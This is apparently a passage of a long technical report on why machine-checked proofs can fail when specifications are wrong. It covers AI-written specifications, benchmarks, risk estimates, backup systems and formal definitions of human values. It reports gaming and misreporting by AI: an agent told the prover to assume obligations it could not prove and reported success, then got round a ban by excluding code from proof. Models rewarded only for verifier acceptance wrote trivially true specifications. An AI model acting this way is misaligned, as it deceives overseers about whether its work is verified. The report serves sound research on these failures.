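The component in Philipp's cost comparison was FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key, meant to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, called parameter sets, which determine how many bits of a message one routine packs into each number in a table. The agent's version of that routine always packed two, which is right only for the smallest set.

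The prover proved every obligation for this code. The smallest set also passed its known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published results for particular inputs. Only the tests for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is better described as a missing property, because nobody had stated formally what the routine should compute. His summary of the collection lists FrodoKEM as proved only free of run-time errors, such as numbers too large to store or reads outside an array, and packing the wrong number of bits causes no such error.

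The other fault was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides compute their encryption keys by applying a hash function, which scrambles its input into a short fixed-length value, to four items in a fixed order. K is a shared secret, H is a hash of the opening messages and X is a letter that identifies the key. The agent swapped two items:

*the standard: hash(K, H, X, session number)*

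*the agent's code: hash(K, X, H, session number)*

The prover again established every obligation. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, seemed to work because it depends on H but not on the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have computed the same wrong keys and communicated successfully, so a test without an independent program could have missed the mistake.

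The number of proof obligations is a poor guide to how much the proofs cover. Philipp reports proofs of what the code computes for some of the simpler components, including the hash functions and AES encryption. For every post-quantum method and for the SSH program, the proofs show only that the code is free of run-time errors.

### How often models write faithful specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models turn a problem in plain English into a formal specification. It used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. For each problem, an agent used the notation of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to write one condition that valid inputs must meet and another that correct outputs must meet.

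The specifications were logical formulas, so the researchers extended a tool that turns such formulas into runnable code. They then tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The agents saw three sample tests, all cases that a specification should accept.

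| Model | Accepted everything it should (%) | Also rejected everything it should (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8 | 24.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8 | 21.5 |

The last column gives the share of specifications that passed every test. Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid case but also at least one invalid one. The last three models scored low partly because they had trouble with the notation, and many of their specifications did not compile. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

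One problem asks for a way to split the whole numbers in a range into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a weaker condition:

*intended: the greatest common divisor of a and b is 1*

*written: a is odd or b is odd*

Two even numbers always share the factor 2, so every correct pair meets the written condition that the numbers are not both even. The pair (3, 6) also meets it, although its numbers share the factor 3. For the range from 3 to 6, a program that returned (4, 5) and (3, 6) would satisfy the specification and give a wrong answer.

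Such failures often have little to do with how hard the problem is to program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and they could reliably test ordinary programs. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. Its specifications also varied between attempts. In three attempts at each of the full set of 581 problems, it wrote a faithful specification at least once for 75.6 per cent of them, but all three times for only 34.8 per cent.

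Agarwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. Of the 191 that compiled but failed a test, it approved 49, or about 26 per cent. That is well above the 6 to 12 per cent that claimcheck missed in Dafny and Lean, but the set-ups differ too much to isolate the reason. For example, claimcheck was tested on planted mistakes, while GPT-5.3-Codex was reviewing its own, and a model may repeat its misunderstanding when it reviews its work.

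Running a specification gives more reliable evidence than asking a model about it, because each failed test is a concrete case that anyone can inspect. But the judge rejected 26 specifications that had passed every test, and some of those may have faults the tests missed.

The software that tests specifications can also fail, and its failures can be mistaken for the model's errors. In *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), Nair, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications in Lean for 189 tasks under four set-ups, and the test software recorded 469 results as something other than a pass. Of these, 357 came with an explicit error in the test software, and the other 112 did not contain enough evidence to show a real mistake.

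### Formal statements that are easier than the problem

A prover can also start from a formal statement someone else wrote. If that statement is easier than the intended problem, a valid proof may establish very little. Nair and colleagues show two reference specifications with this fault from CLEVER, a curated benchmark of Lean tasks.

| Task | Intended | Formal statement in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
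| Add x and y | The program returns x + y. | There is a number r such that, if the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. |
| Area of a triangle with side a and height h | The program returns ah/2. | If a = 0, then the result is 0 and, if a ≠ 0, twice the result divided by a is h. |

The triangle statement constrains the result only when a = 0. As Nair and colleagues point out, it therefore allows the result 999 for a = 2 and h = 3. A program that always returned 0 would satisfy the statement for every triangle.

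The addition statement is worse, because every program satisfies it. Suppose a program returns 7 for 2 + 2, and choose r = 4. The program does not return 4, so the "if" part is false and the implication holds. The statement should have read "the program returns r *and* r − x − y = 0". Nair and colleagues treat the original statement as equivalent to ordinary addition and do not mention the fault, though they were examining this example.

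Erdős problem 124 shows how a small difference in wording can matter in research mathematics. The problem concerns sets of different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question, which has two versions, is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, with each power of each number used at most once.

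| | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Powers allowed | dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹, … for any fixed k ≥ 1 | 1, d, d², … |
| Extra condition | The chosen numbers have no common factor | None |

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published the harder version as a conjecture in 1996. In late 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of the easier version.

Allowing the number 1 makes the problem short work:

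1. List all the powers in increasing order, with one copy of 1 for each chosen number. Let M be the next power on the list, and assume that sums of the earlier powers reach every whole number up to their total, T.
2. For each d, the earlier powers are 1, d, d² and so on, up to just before some power dᵉ that is at least M. They add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1).
3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so T is at least M − 1.
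4. Sums without M reach every number up to T, and sums with M reach every number from M to T + M. Since M is at most T + 1, there is no gap.

Repeating the step reaches every whole number. Without the 1s, each chosen number contributes 1 less to the total in step 2, so T may fall short of M − 1 and gaps can appear. The Lean proof is valid but does not settle the harder version.

Misstated problems are likely to be overrepresented among a prover's early successes. Suppose a collection has 1,000 formal statements of open problems, 20 of which are easy only because they are misstated. If a prover solves 15 of those 20 and 5 of the other 980, three quarters of the problems it solves are misstated, compared with 2 per cent of the collection. A surprising proof is therefore a reason to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

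### Misreading and cheapest satisfaction

A specification can be wrong because its writer misread the requirement or made a mistake in expressing it. It can also be wrong because a search kept whatever passed the available check with the least effort, which can happen without any misunderstanding of the requirement. The search may be an agent retrying until the prover accepts its work, or a training process that rewards acceptance.

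The direction of the errors helps to distinguish misreadings from attempts to satisfy the task with the least effort. Misreadings can make a specification too strong or too weak, whereas least-effort attempts push it towards whatever is easier to prove.

Several of the failures look like misreadings because they did not make the proof easier. Swapping two items in the SSH key saved no proof work. In another Codeforces problem, which asks how many grid points lie inside at least one of several circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a long specification that rejected the correct answer, 13, in a case with two circles. A third problem guarantees that all but one of the given rectangles share a point. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both left out this guarantee. That would have made a correct program harder to verify, because the proof could not use the guarantee.

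Other cases are ambiguous. In one problem, the task is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a function that compares two rectangles by P²/S, but never used it in the specification. The specification therefore accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a value of about 17.1, when the available sticks could also form a square, with a value of 16. The unused function suggests the model had not misread the problem. It may have lost track of the condition or dropped it to finish sooner, and the sample tests could not have revealed the omission.

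Philipp gives the clearest case of an agent meeting a proof requirement in the easiest way available. When the agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against such commands to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using them for this purpose, but later used a different setting to exclude code from proof in many places. Banning that setting entirely was impractical because it has legitimate uses.

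#### What happens when training rewards only the proof

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) provide the best quantitative evidence in *Re:Form*. They trained small language models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One version of the reward depended only on correct syntax and acceptance by the verifier. Another also rewarded specifications at least as strong as a reference, meaning that they allow every input the reference allows and guarantee at least as much about the output.

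The results for the largest model were:

| Training | Accepted by the verifier (%) | At least as strong as the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| Examples, then reward for acceptance | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| Examples, then reward for acceptance and strength | 85.9 | 55.3 |

Rewarding acceptance raised the acceptance rate by about 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. Models trained this way left out clauses that were hard to prove and added ones that were trivially true, such as "11 > 10". In one example, a program searches a grid for a cell marked *p*. The reference specification required the returned position to contain *p*. The specification written by the model rewarded only for acceptance required little more than that the coordinates be at least −1 and less than the grid size.

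Only the reward had changed, while the programs and the verifier's reliability stayed the same. This comparison is therefore much stronger evidence than any single faulty specification that AI systems satisfy a reward in the easiest way available.

Yan and colleagues also analysed 115 failures of a smaller model trained with the reward for strength. They classified 60 as weak specifications, 51 as specifications the verifier could not prove and only 4 as trivial. The stricter reward seems to have removed most obvious shortcuts, and Yan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to the task's difficulty. These counts come from a sample of failures, so they don't show what share of all the model's specifications were weak.

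The label "weak" should also be read with caution, because another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the references. One reference, for a program that handles weather data, required every entry to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius, even though the entries included humidity and air pressure. The trained model's specification instead required humidity and pressure not to be negative, which makes more sense, although it set no limit on temperature. Yan and colleagues present the trained model's version as an example of a weak specification. Some of the 60 were also in this group because the software could not parse the comparison with the reference.

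Even a stronger check can miss a useless specification if it scores only outputs. Nair and colleagues deliberately built a specification that accepted all the right outputs in their tests and rejected all the wrong ones, but its input condition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, so the specification was vacuous for those inputs. They did not measure how often models produce such specifications.

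### Errors in specifications that people had approved

Automated checks have also found errors that people overlooked. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, that an empty result always satisfied, the same gap that mutation testing exposed in the program for shared items. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". Across the collection, the checks found three specifications with wrong labels and two with contradictions caused by copying and pasting. The checks tested each specification symbolically against known inputs and outputs, without relying on a model's judgement.

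There is less evidence that models find such errors. In the triangle task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the correct formula where the benchmark's reference was wrong, but nobody had asked it to look for a mistake. Nair and colleagues found the fault by comparing the two statements. This suggests that reviewers could check a specification by having a model write its own version from the plain-language requirement and then examining every disagreement.

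Someone still has to interpret the disagreements. In the addition task, the model's specification was right and the reference specification was vacuous. An automatic tool could not prove the two equivalent because they are not, but Nair and colleagues attributed the failure to the limits of the proof search.

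## Estimating the risk that a proof leaves

Faulty specifications get past provers, reviewers and language models, but counting them does not show how far to trust a particular system. That requires estimating the system's residual risk as a probability. Nobody can measure this probability directly before the system has run, but an analyst can work out its components and which of them is likely to dominate.

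### Splitting the risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined scientific reports that give a very low probability for a catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A report of this kind really gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

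*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Here P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion, but its readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The second product is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

It is not pessimistic to estimate that one in a thousand arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones get. Most retractions are due to honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

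Let X be a serious failure of a verified system, and let A mean that the system's specification has no serious error. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Chance of this case | Chance of disaster in this case | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification seriously wrong | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Specification right | 95% | one in a million | 0.000095% |

The total is about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the faulty specification. Better proof tools might reduce the one in a million to one in a billion, but the total would still be about 1 per cent. Halving either the 5 per cent or the 20 per cent would halve the total. The 20 per cent is as uncertain as the 5 per cent, since the known specification errors in IronFleet and CompCert caused no reported harm, and errors in a value definition might be more or less harmful.

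Ord and colleagues also divide the soundness of an argument into three parts. T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct:

*P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)*

To predict an asteroid's path, for example, one takes a theory of gravity, builds a model that includes some planets and omits others, and does the arithmetic. A machine-checked proof is like very reliable arithmetic. It can bring P(C) close to 1, but P(A) cannot exceed the chance that the theory and the model are adequate.

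Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk close to zero, the possibility of a flaw in its argument should raise the estimate. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims, but there is almost no room below a figure that is already so small. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a correctness proof, which claims that the program will never depart from its specification.

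### How length matters

The chance of a specification error should grow with the length of the specification. Suppose a specification has *n* clauses and each is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. One clause is right with probability 1 − *e*, so all of them are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

*1 − (1 − e)ⁿ*

With *e* = 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 clauses, the results are:

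| Clauses | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

The error rate is again invented, but 5,000 clauses is a realistic length, since seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines. The writers would have to make no more than about one error in 500,000 clauses to bring the chance of any error in 5,000 clauses down to 1 per cent.

The model is too crude to use as a forecast, partly because errors cluster. Suppose the 5,000 clauses fall into 100 groups of 50, and all the clauses in a group rely on one shared definition, so they are right or wrong together. If each group is wrong with probability 0.0001, the expected number of wrong clauses is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one error falls from 39 per cent to 1 per cent. Each error, however, makes 50 clauses wrong at once. Amazon's mistaken definition of a valid byte buffer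 was an error of this type.

Most errors are also harmless, and people find some of the others while proving and using the system. If one error in ten is serious and people find four out of five of those before anyone depends on the system, *e* falls to 0.000002 and the chance of a serious error surviving is again about 1 per cent. These figures are guesses too, and they assume people have some way to find the errors.

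Other faults make the model too optimistic. Clauses that are individually correct can contradict each other, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of clauses. The formula also leaves out rules that nobody wrote down, such as the missing rule about packet numbers in WPA2. The calculation shows that a low error rate per clause is weak reassurance about a long specification, but a figure such as 39 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real chance of error.

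### What testing can establish

It would be better to measure the risk by running the system many times and counting the failures, but this takes too long when failures must be very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion, a typical requirement where lives depend on the software. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

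Repairing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement does not help much. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs one at a time from six programs. If one program's trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The limit depends on how often the system has to act. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of only 16 days. They add that such systems are rare in their field, and that someone has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than running the test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case,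 though probably not in all.

Testing can support more modest claims. If a system fails each test with probability *p*, it passes N independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 tests has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 in a row, so passing all 3,000 is fairly good evidence that a system fails less often than once in 1,000. The tests must resemble real use, and the testers must judge the results by what people want. Checking the results against the specification adds almost nothing, because the proof already shows that the program meets it.

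If no such test is possible, N is zero and (1 − *p*)ᴺ equals 1 for every *p*. The absence of failures is then equally likely whether the system is excellent or terrible, so it is not evidence of either. Butler and Finelli concluded that, at very high levels of reliability, people would have to use extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning" to choose between methods such as formal verification and backup programs. People are in the same position with a specification that nobody can try out, even if they need only modest reliability. They have to rely on arguments that the specification is right, and the 5 per cent in the earlier example remains a guess.

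### A backup that may be perfect

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. Engineers add backup systems for a similar reason. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system is much simpler and does not rely on software.

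Multiplying the two systems' failure rates is unsafe because some demands are harder than others, so a demand that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply safely by replacing the failure rate of the simple system, B, with the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Let *pA* be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a random demand, and *pB* the probability that B is imperfect.

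1. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect, whichever demand arrives. Once *pA* and *pB* are known, A's failure on one demand gives no information about whether B is imperfect.
4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most *pA* × *pB*.

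If *pA* is one in 1,000 and *pB* is one in 100, the limit is one in 100,000.

The argument requires that B never fail if it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby note that "B has a valid proof" cannot replace "B is perfect", because the specification may be flawed. A proof is a good reason to lower *pB* only if there are also good reasons to think that the specification covers the critical properties. B must also be simple enough for perfection to be believable. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues repeat this condition in their follow-up paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017).

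In practice nobody knows *pA* and *pB*, and the estimates may not be independent. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, people should become less confident in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability, C, that some common cause defeats both systems. The limit becomes:

*C + (1 − C) × pA × pB*

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the limit in the example to about two in 100,000. Suppose engineers then improve both systems until *pA* and *pB* are each one in 10,000. The product falls to one in 100 million, but C keeps the limit just above one in 100,000.

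A specification that both systems share belongs in C. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it is seriously wrong, the limit is at least 5 per cent, however good the two systems are. This limit is pessimistic because the formula assumes that a common fault causes failure on every demand. Even so, improving A or B would not fix the fault.

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one rated healthier was in charge. It produced correct commands, but a fault stopped it from sending them. A separate fuel-level monitor could raise an alarm, but the warning computer discarded that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken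 idea of what made a fuel computer healthy, which had entered the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer. They recommend that backups check statements about the safety of the whole system, such as how much fuel each tank should hold, rather than the detailed requirements of one component.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Independence is also a problem when several people write the same program. Three programs might vote on each answer, in the hope that two correct ones will outvote a faulty one. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch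 a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those, eight did. If failures had been independent, about 127 joint failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence with high statistical confidence. About half the faults they found affected more than one program. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.

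Supporters of voting objected that Knight and Leveson had used students and a casual development process. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study with 20 programs had reached the same conclusion. They also stressed that they had not called voting useless. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while a voting group of three failed on about 40.

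In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests.

| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
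| Average failures per million tests, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17 for the students but only about 3 for the agents. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that AI agents have more mistakes in common than people do.

The two teams used the same specification but disagree about its role in the errors. Knight and Leveson had revised it after an earlier experiment and thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguities or gaps in it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in it. Each team could be right about its own programs, or Knight and Leveson may have missed unclear passages because they knew what the document was supposed to mean. Shape of Code reports no known published study that measures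 how much a shared specification contributes to joint failures.

#### Writing a specification twice

To avoid relying on a single specification, two people can write it separately and compare the results. Knight and Leveson mention an early project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that did this with two formal specifications and checked mathematically that they agreed before anyone wrote the program. Knight and Leveson remark that only the notation was independent in another project, where one person wrote all three specifications in different languages.

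Comparing two writers' specifications misses an error only if both writers make it. Suppose each writer has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious error, and let *s* be the chance that the second writer makes the same error as the first. An error then survives with probability 5% × *s*. If *s* is also 5 per cent, this is 0.25 per cent. If *s* is 50 per cent because both writers find the same point confusing, the second specification only halves the risk, from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

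Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to expect *s* to be well above the value for independent errors, but it does not give a figure. They counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same test, even if their wrong answers differed. Comparing two specifications would expose such a difference, so writing a specification twice may work better than the number of joint failures suggests, although somebody still has to settle the disagreements.

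Two AI systems could write the specifications cheaply, but their errors also overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. But comparing two specifications will not reveal a mistake they share, whatever its cause.

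The benefit of adding more models shrinks quickly. If *k* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, together they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models on a set of forecasting questions. On those questions, ten copies of one model would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for writing specifications, which is a different task. Even if specification writers made no errors of their own in common, they would share any gap in the informal request they started from.

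## Formal definitions of human values and what can be checked in them

Two people who separately write a specification of human values don't even have an agreed informal request to start from. Still, a few people have defined human values precisely enough for readers to find specific faults in the definitions. June Ku, who has a background in philosophy and programming, published the main example, MetaEthical.AI, in 2019. Paul Christiano and the team of Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson used a different approach.

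Ku's definition produces a utility function, which ranks or scores possible outcomes so that an AI system can aim for the best one. Roughly, the definition starts with every adult human brain, derives what each person would value after reasoning well by their own standards, and searches for a compromise between the results.

Ku wrote the definition as a program in setlX, a little-known language. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains that setlX builds everything from sets, so the code resembles ordinary mathematics. The language also gave Ku a compiler to catch mistakes and a console for trying out individual functions. Ku then turned the code into an English outline of about 4,800 words, announced in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

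Nobody can run the program on its intended inputs, because Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete, detailed causal model of the world and the brains in it. The goal is to define exactly what an AI system should aim for and leave engineers to find workable approximations. Ku compares the project to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that also needs unlimited computation.

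### How Ku's definition works

The program's main function takes a model of the world and a set of models of brains. Each is a causal model as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it, a set of variables and the rules by which some determine others. For example, one could use a model of a room's heater, window and temperature to work out what would happen if somebody opened the window. Ku's brain models describe, at a much finer level, how each state of the brain leads to the next.

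#### From a brain to a decision algorithm

A brain model contains only causes and effects, so the program next looks for a decision algorithm, a description of the same brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure. Let *s* be a brain state, B the rule that gives the brain's next state, D the rule that gives the algorithm's next state, and *f* a translation from brain states into the algorithm's terms. Leaving out the senses, the requirement is roughly:

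*f(B(s)) = D(f(s))*

Suppose that in state *s* a hungry woman sees an apple. One can let her brain run until her arm moves, then translate the result as "she decides to take the apple". Or one can first translate *s* as "she wants food and believes there is an apple here", then run the algorithm on that translation to get the decision. Both routes must give the same decision. Refinement proofs for kernels pair the states of two systems in much the same way.

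Many algorithms can pass this test, so Ku ranks them. An algorithm ranks higher if it is a shorter description of the brain's behavior, has consistent probabilities, chooses effective means to its ends and explains more of the brain.

These criteria can settle cases that behaviour alone leaves open. If the woman always takes an apple over an onion, she may prefer apples and choose what she likes most. Or she may prefer onions and choose what she likes least. Both descriptions fit everything she does and are about equally short, but the second implies that she is bad at getting what she wants, so Ku's criteria favour the first. The criteria also require a description to explain as much as possible. Without that requirement, a description of a single reflex could score well because it would be short and free of contradictions, much as the empty list satisfied the weak sorting property.

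#### What the symbols mean

The program then has to interpret the algorithm's symbols. The simplest ones refer to sensations, and Ku builds the others by combining these logically and causally. For example, if one symbol stands for a red patch and another for a sweet taste, a third might mean "whatever causes both", which could be an apple. The program assigns a complex meaning like this only if it explains the brain better than a simpler one would.

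One reader objected that a brain's inner workings do not determine what its goals are about. For example, two identical thermostats have different goals if one controls a heater and the other an air conditioner. Ku replied that what a term refers to depends on the world, but the rule for picking out the referent is in the person's brain. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals, yet they differ in meaning because the rules differ. Ku's position is a respectable one in a long-running philosophical dispute, but if it is wrong, the later steps will work with misread values.

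#### From present values to rational ones

People have preferences about what to do, and also standards for what to value and how to decide, which Ku calls higher-order preferences. The definition is meant to identify the values a person would reach by following those standards better. Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The current version simulates every possible future of the person and combines the values of these future selves. It gives more weight to futures that are more likely, that better satisfy the person's own standards and that contain fewer unrelated distortions of value.

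Suppose Ann prefers a wood stove to a heat pump because she believes wood smoke is harmless, and one of her standards is to give up any preference that depends on a factual mistake. If the three futures below are equally likely, they might count as follows:

| Possible future | Satisfies her own standard? | Free of unrelated changes? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann learns about smoke and comes to prefer the heat pump | Yes | Yes | High |
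| Ann never learns about smoke and keeps her preference | No | Yes | Lower |
| A head injury makes Ann stop caring about her health | No | No | Very low |

A reader of the outline asked how to tell a distortion from a genuine value, since the same preference may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. The rule is definite, but the program can apply it correctly only if it has first identified those standards. If an earlier step mistakes one of Ann's habits for a standard, the program will treat changes that preserve the habit as improvements.

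#### Combining people

Finally, the program restates each person's values in terms of things in the world so that it can compare them. It then applies a social welfare function, a rule that combines many people's preferences into one set. In the outline, Ku likens the result to a centre of gravity among the individual preferences.

A reader found a serious fault in this step. Ku had represented preferences as rankings of outcomes, and a ranking does not settle what to do when the outcome is uncertain. The two people below rank the outcomes in the same order, but differ in how strongly they prefer one to another:

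| | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome | Even chance of best or worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Middle outcome |
| Second person | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 | The gamble |

With only the ranking, the AI system could not tell which choice to make, and it would face this problem constantly because it could rarely be certain of the outcomes of its actions. Ku accepted the point and said the rankings would probably have to cover gambles as well as outcomes.

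The same reader pointed out that the compromise depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. For example, suppose the rule chooses the order with the fewest disagreements, where each person adds one disagreement for every pair of outcomes they rank the other way round. Ku's rule may measure disagreement differently. Five people rank three outcomes X, Y, Z from best to worst, four rank them Y, Z, X, and four rank them Z, X, Y. Now split Z into two outcomes that everybody is indifferent between, such as the same future with a coin showing heads or tails.

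| Compromise | Disagreements with Z as one outcome | Disagreements with Z as two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 16 | 28 |
| Y, Z, X | 18 | 27 |
| Z, X, Y | 18 | 32 |

The other three orders do worse in both cases. The best outcome changes from X to Y, although nobody has changed their mind, because every disagreement about Z now counts twice. Ku replied that the first version assumes that the correct division of the world is supplied, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI system's own model of the world. The correctness of the division thus becomes an environment assumption, which a proof about the AI system would not establish.

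### Two indirect definitions

Christiano's proposal is a form of indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining values through a process that would discover them. In the blog post *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

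*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an outside reader's critique, summarises the definition as adopting whatever utility function a mathematical model of one human brain would settle on if it could reflect on ethics for centuries in a specified environment. This is exact in the same way as "the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰", although nobody could count those primes.

The critique's main objection is that technical choices in such a model are also moral choices. For example, people tend to be less generous when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about suffering. Similar questions arise about which person to model, in what environment and for how long, and hardly anyone has reliable intuitions about how long the simulation should run.

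Specifying a person's brain is also hazardous. One might define it as the shortest program that reproduces the person's recorded behaviour. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses how a definition of this type can go wrong. The shortest program may describe a whole universe that contains the person, or someone with far more computing power might simulate the person and control the results.

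Leake and Persson's proposal is QACI, short for "question–answer counterfactual interval". It avoids modelling a brain separately and defines values through the answer that somebody would have given to a different question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, give the mathematics in one long post. The construction works roughly as follows:

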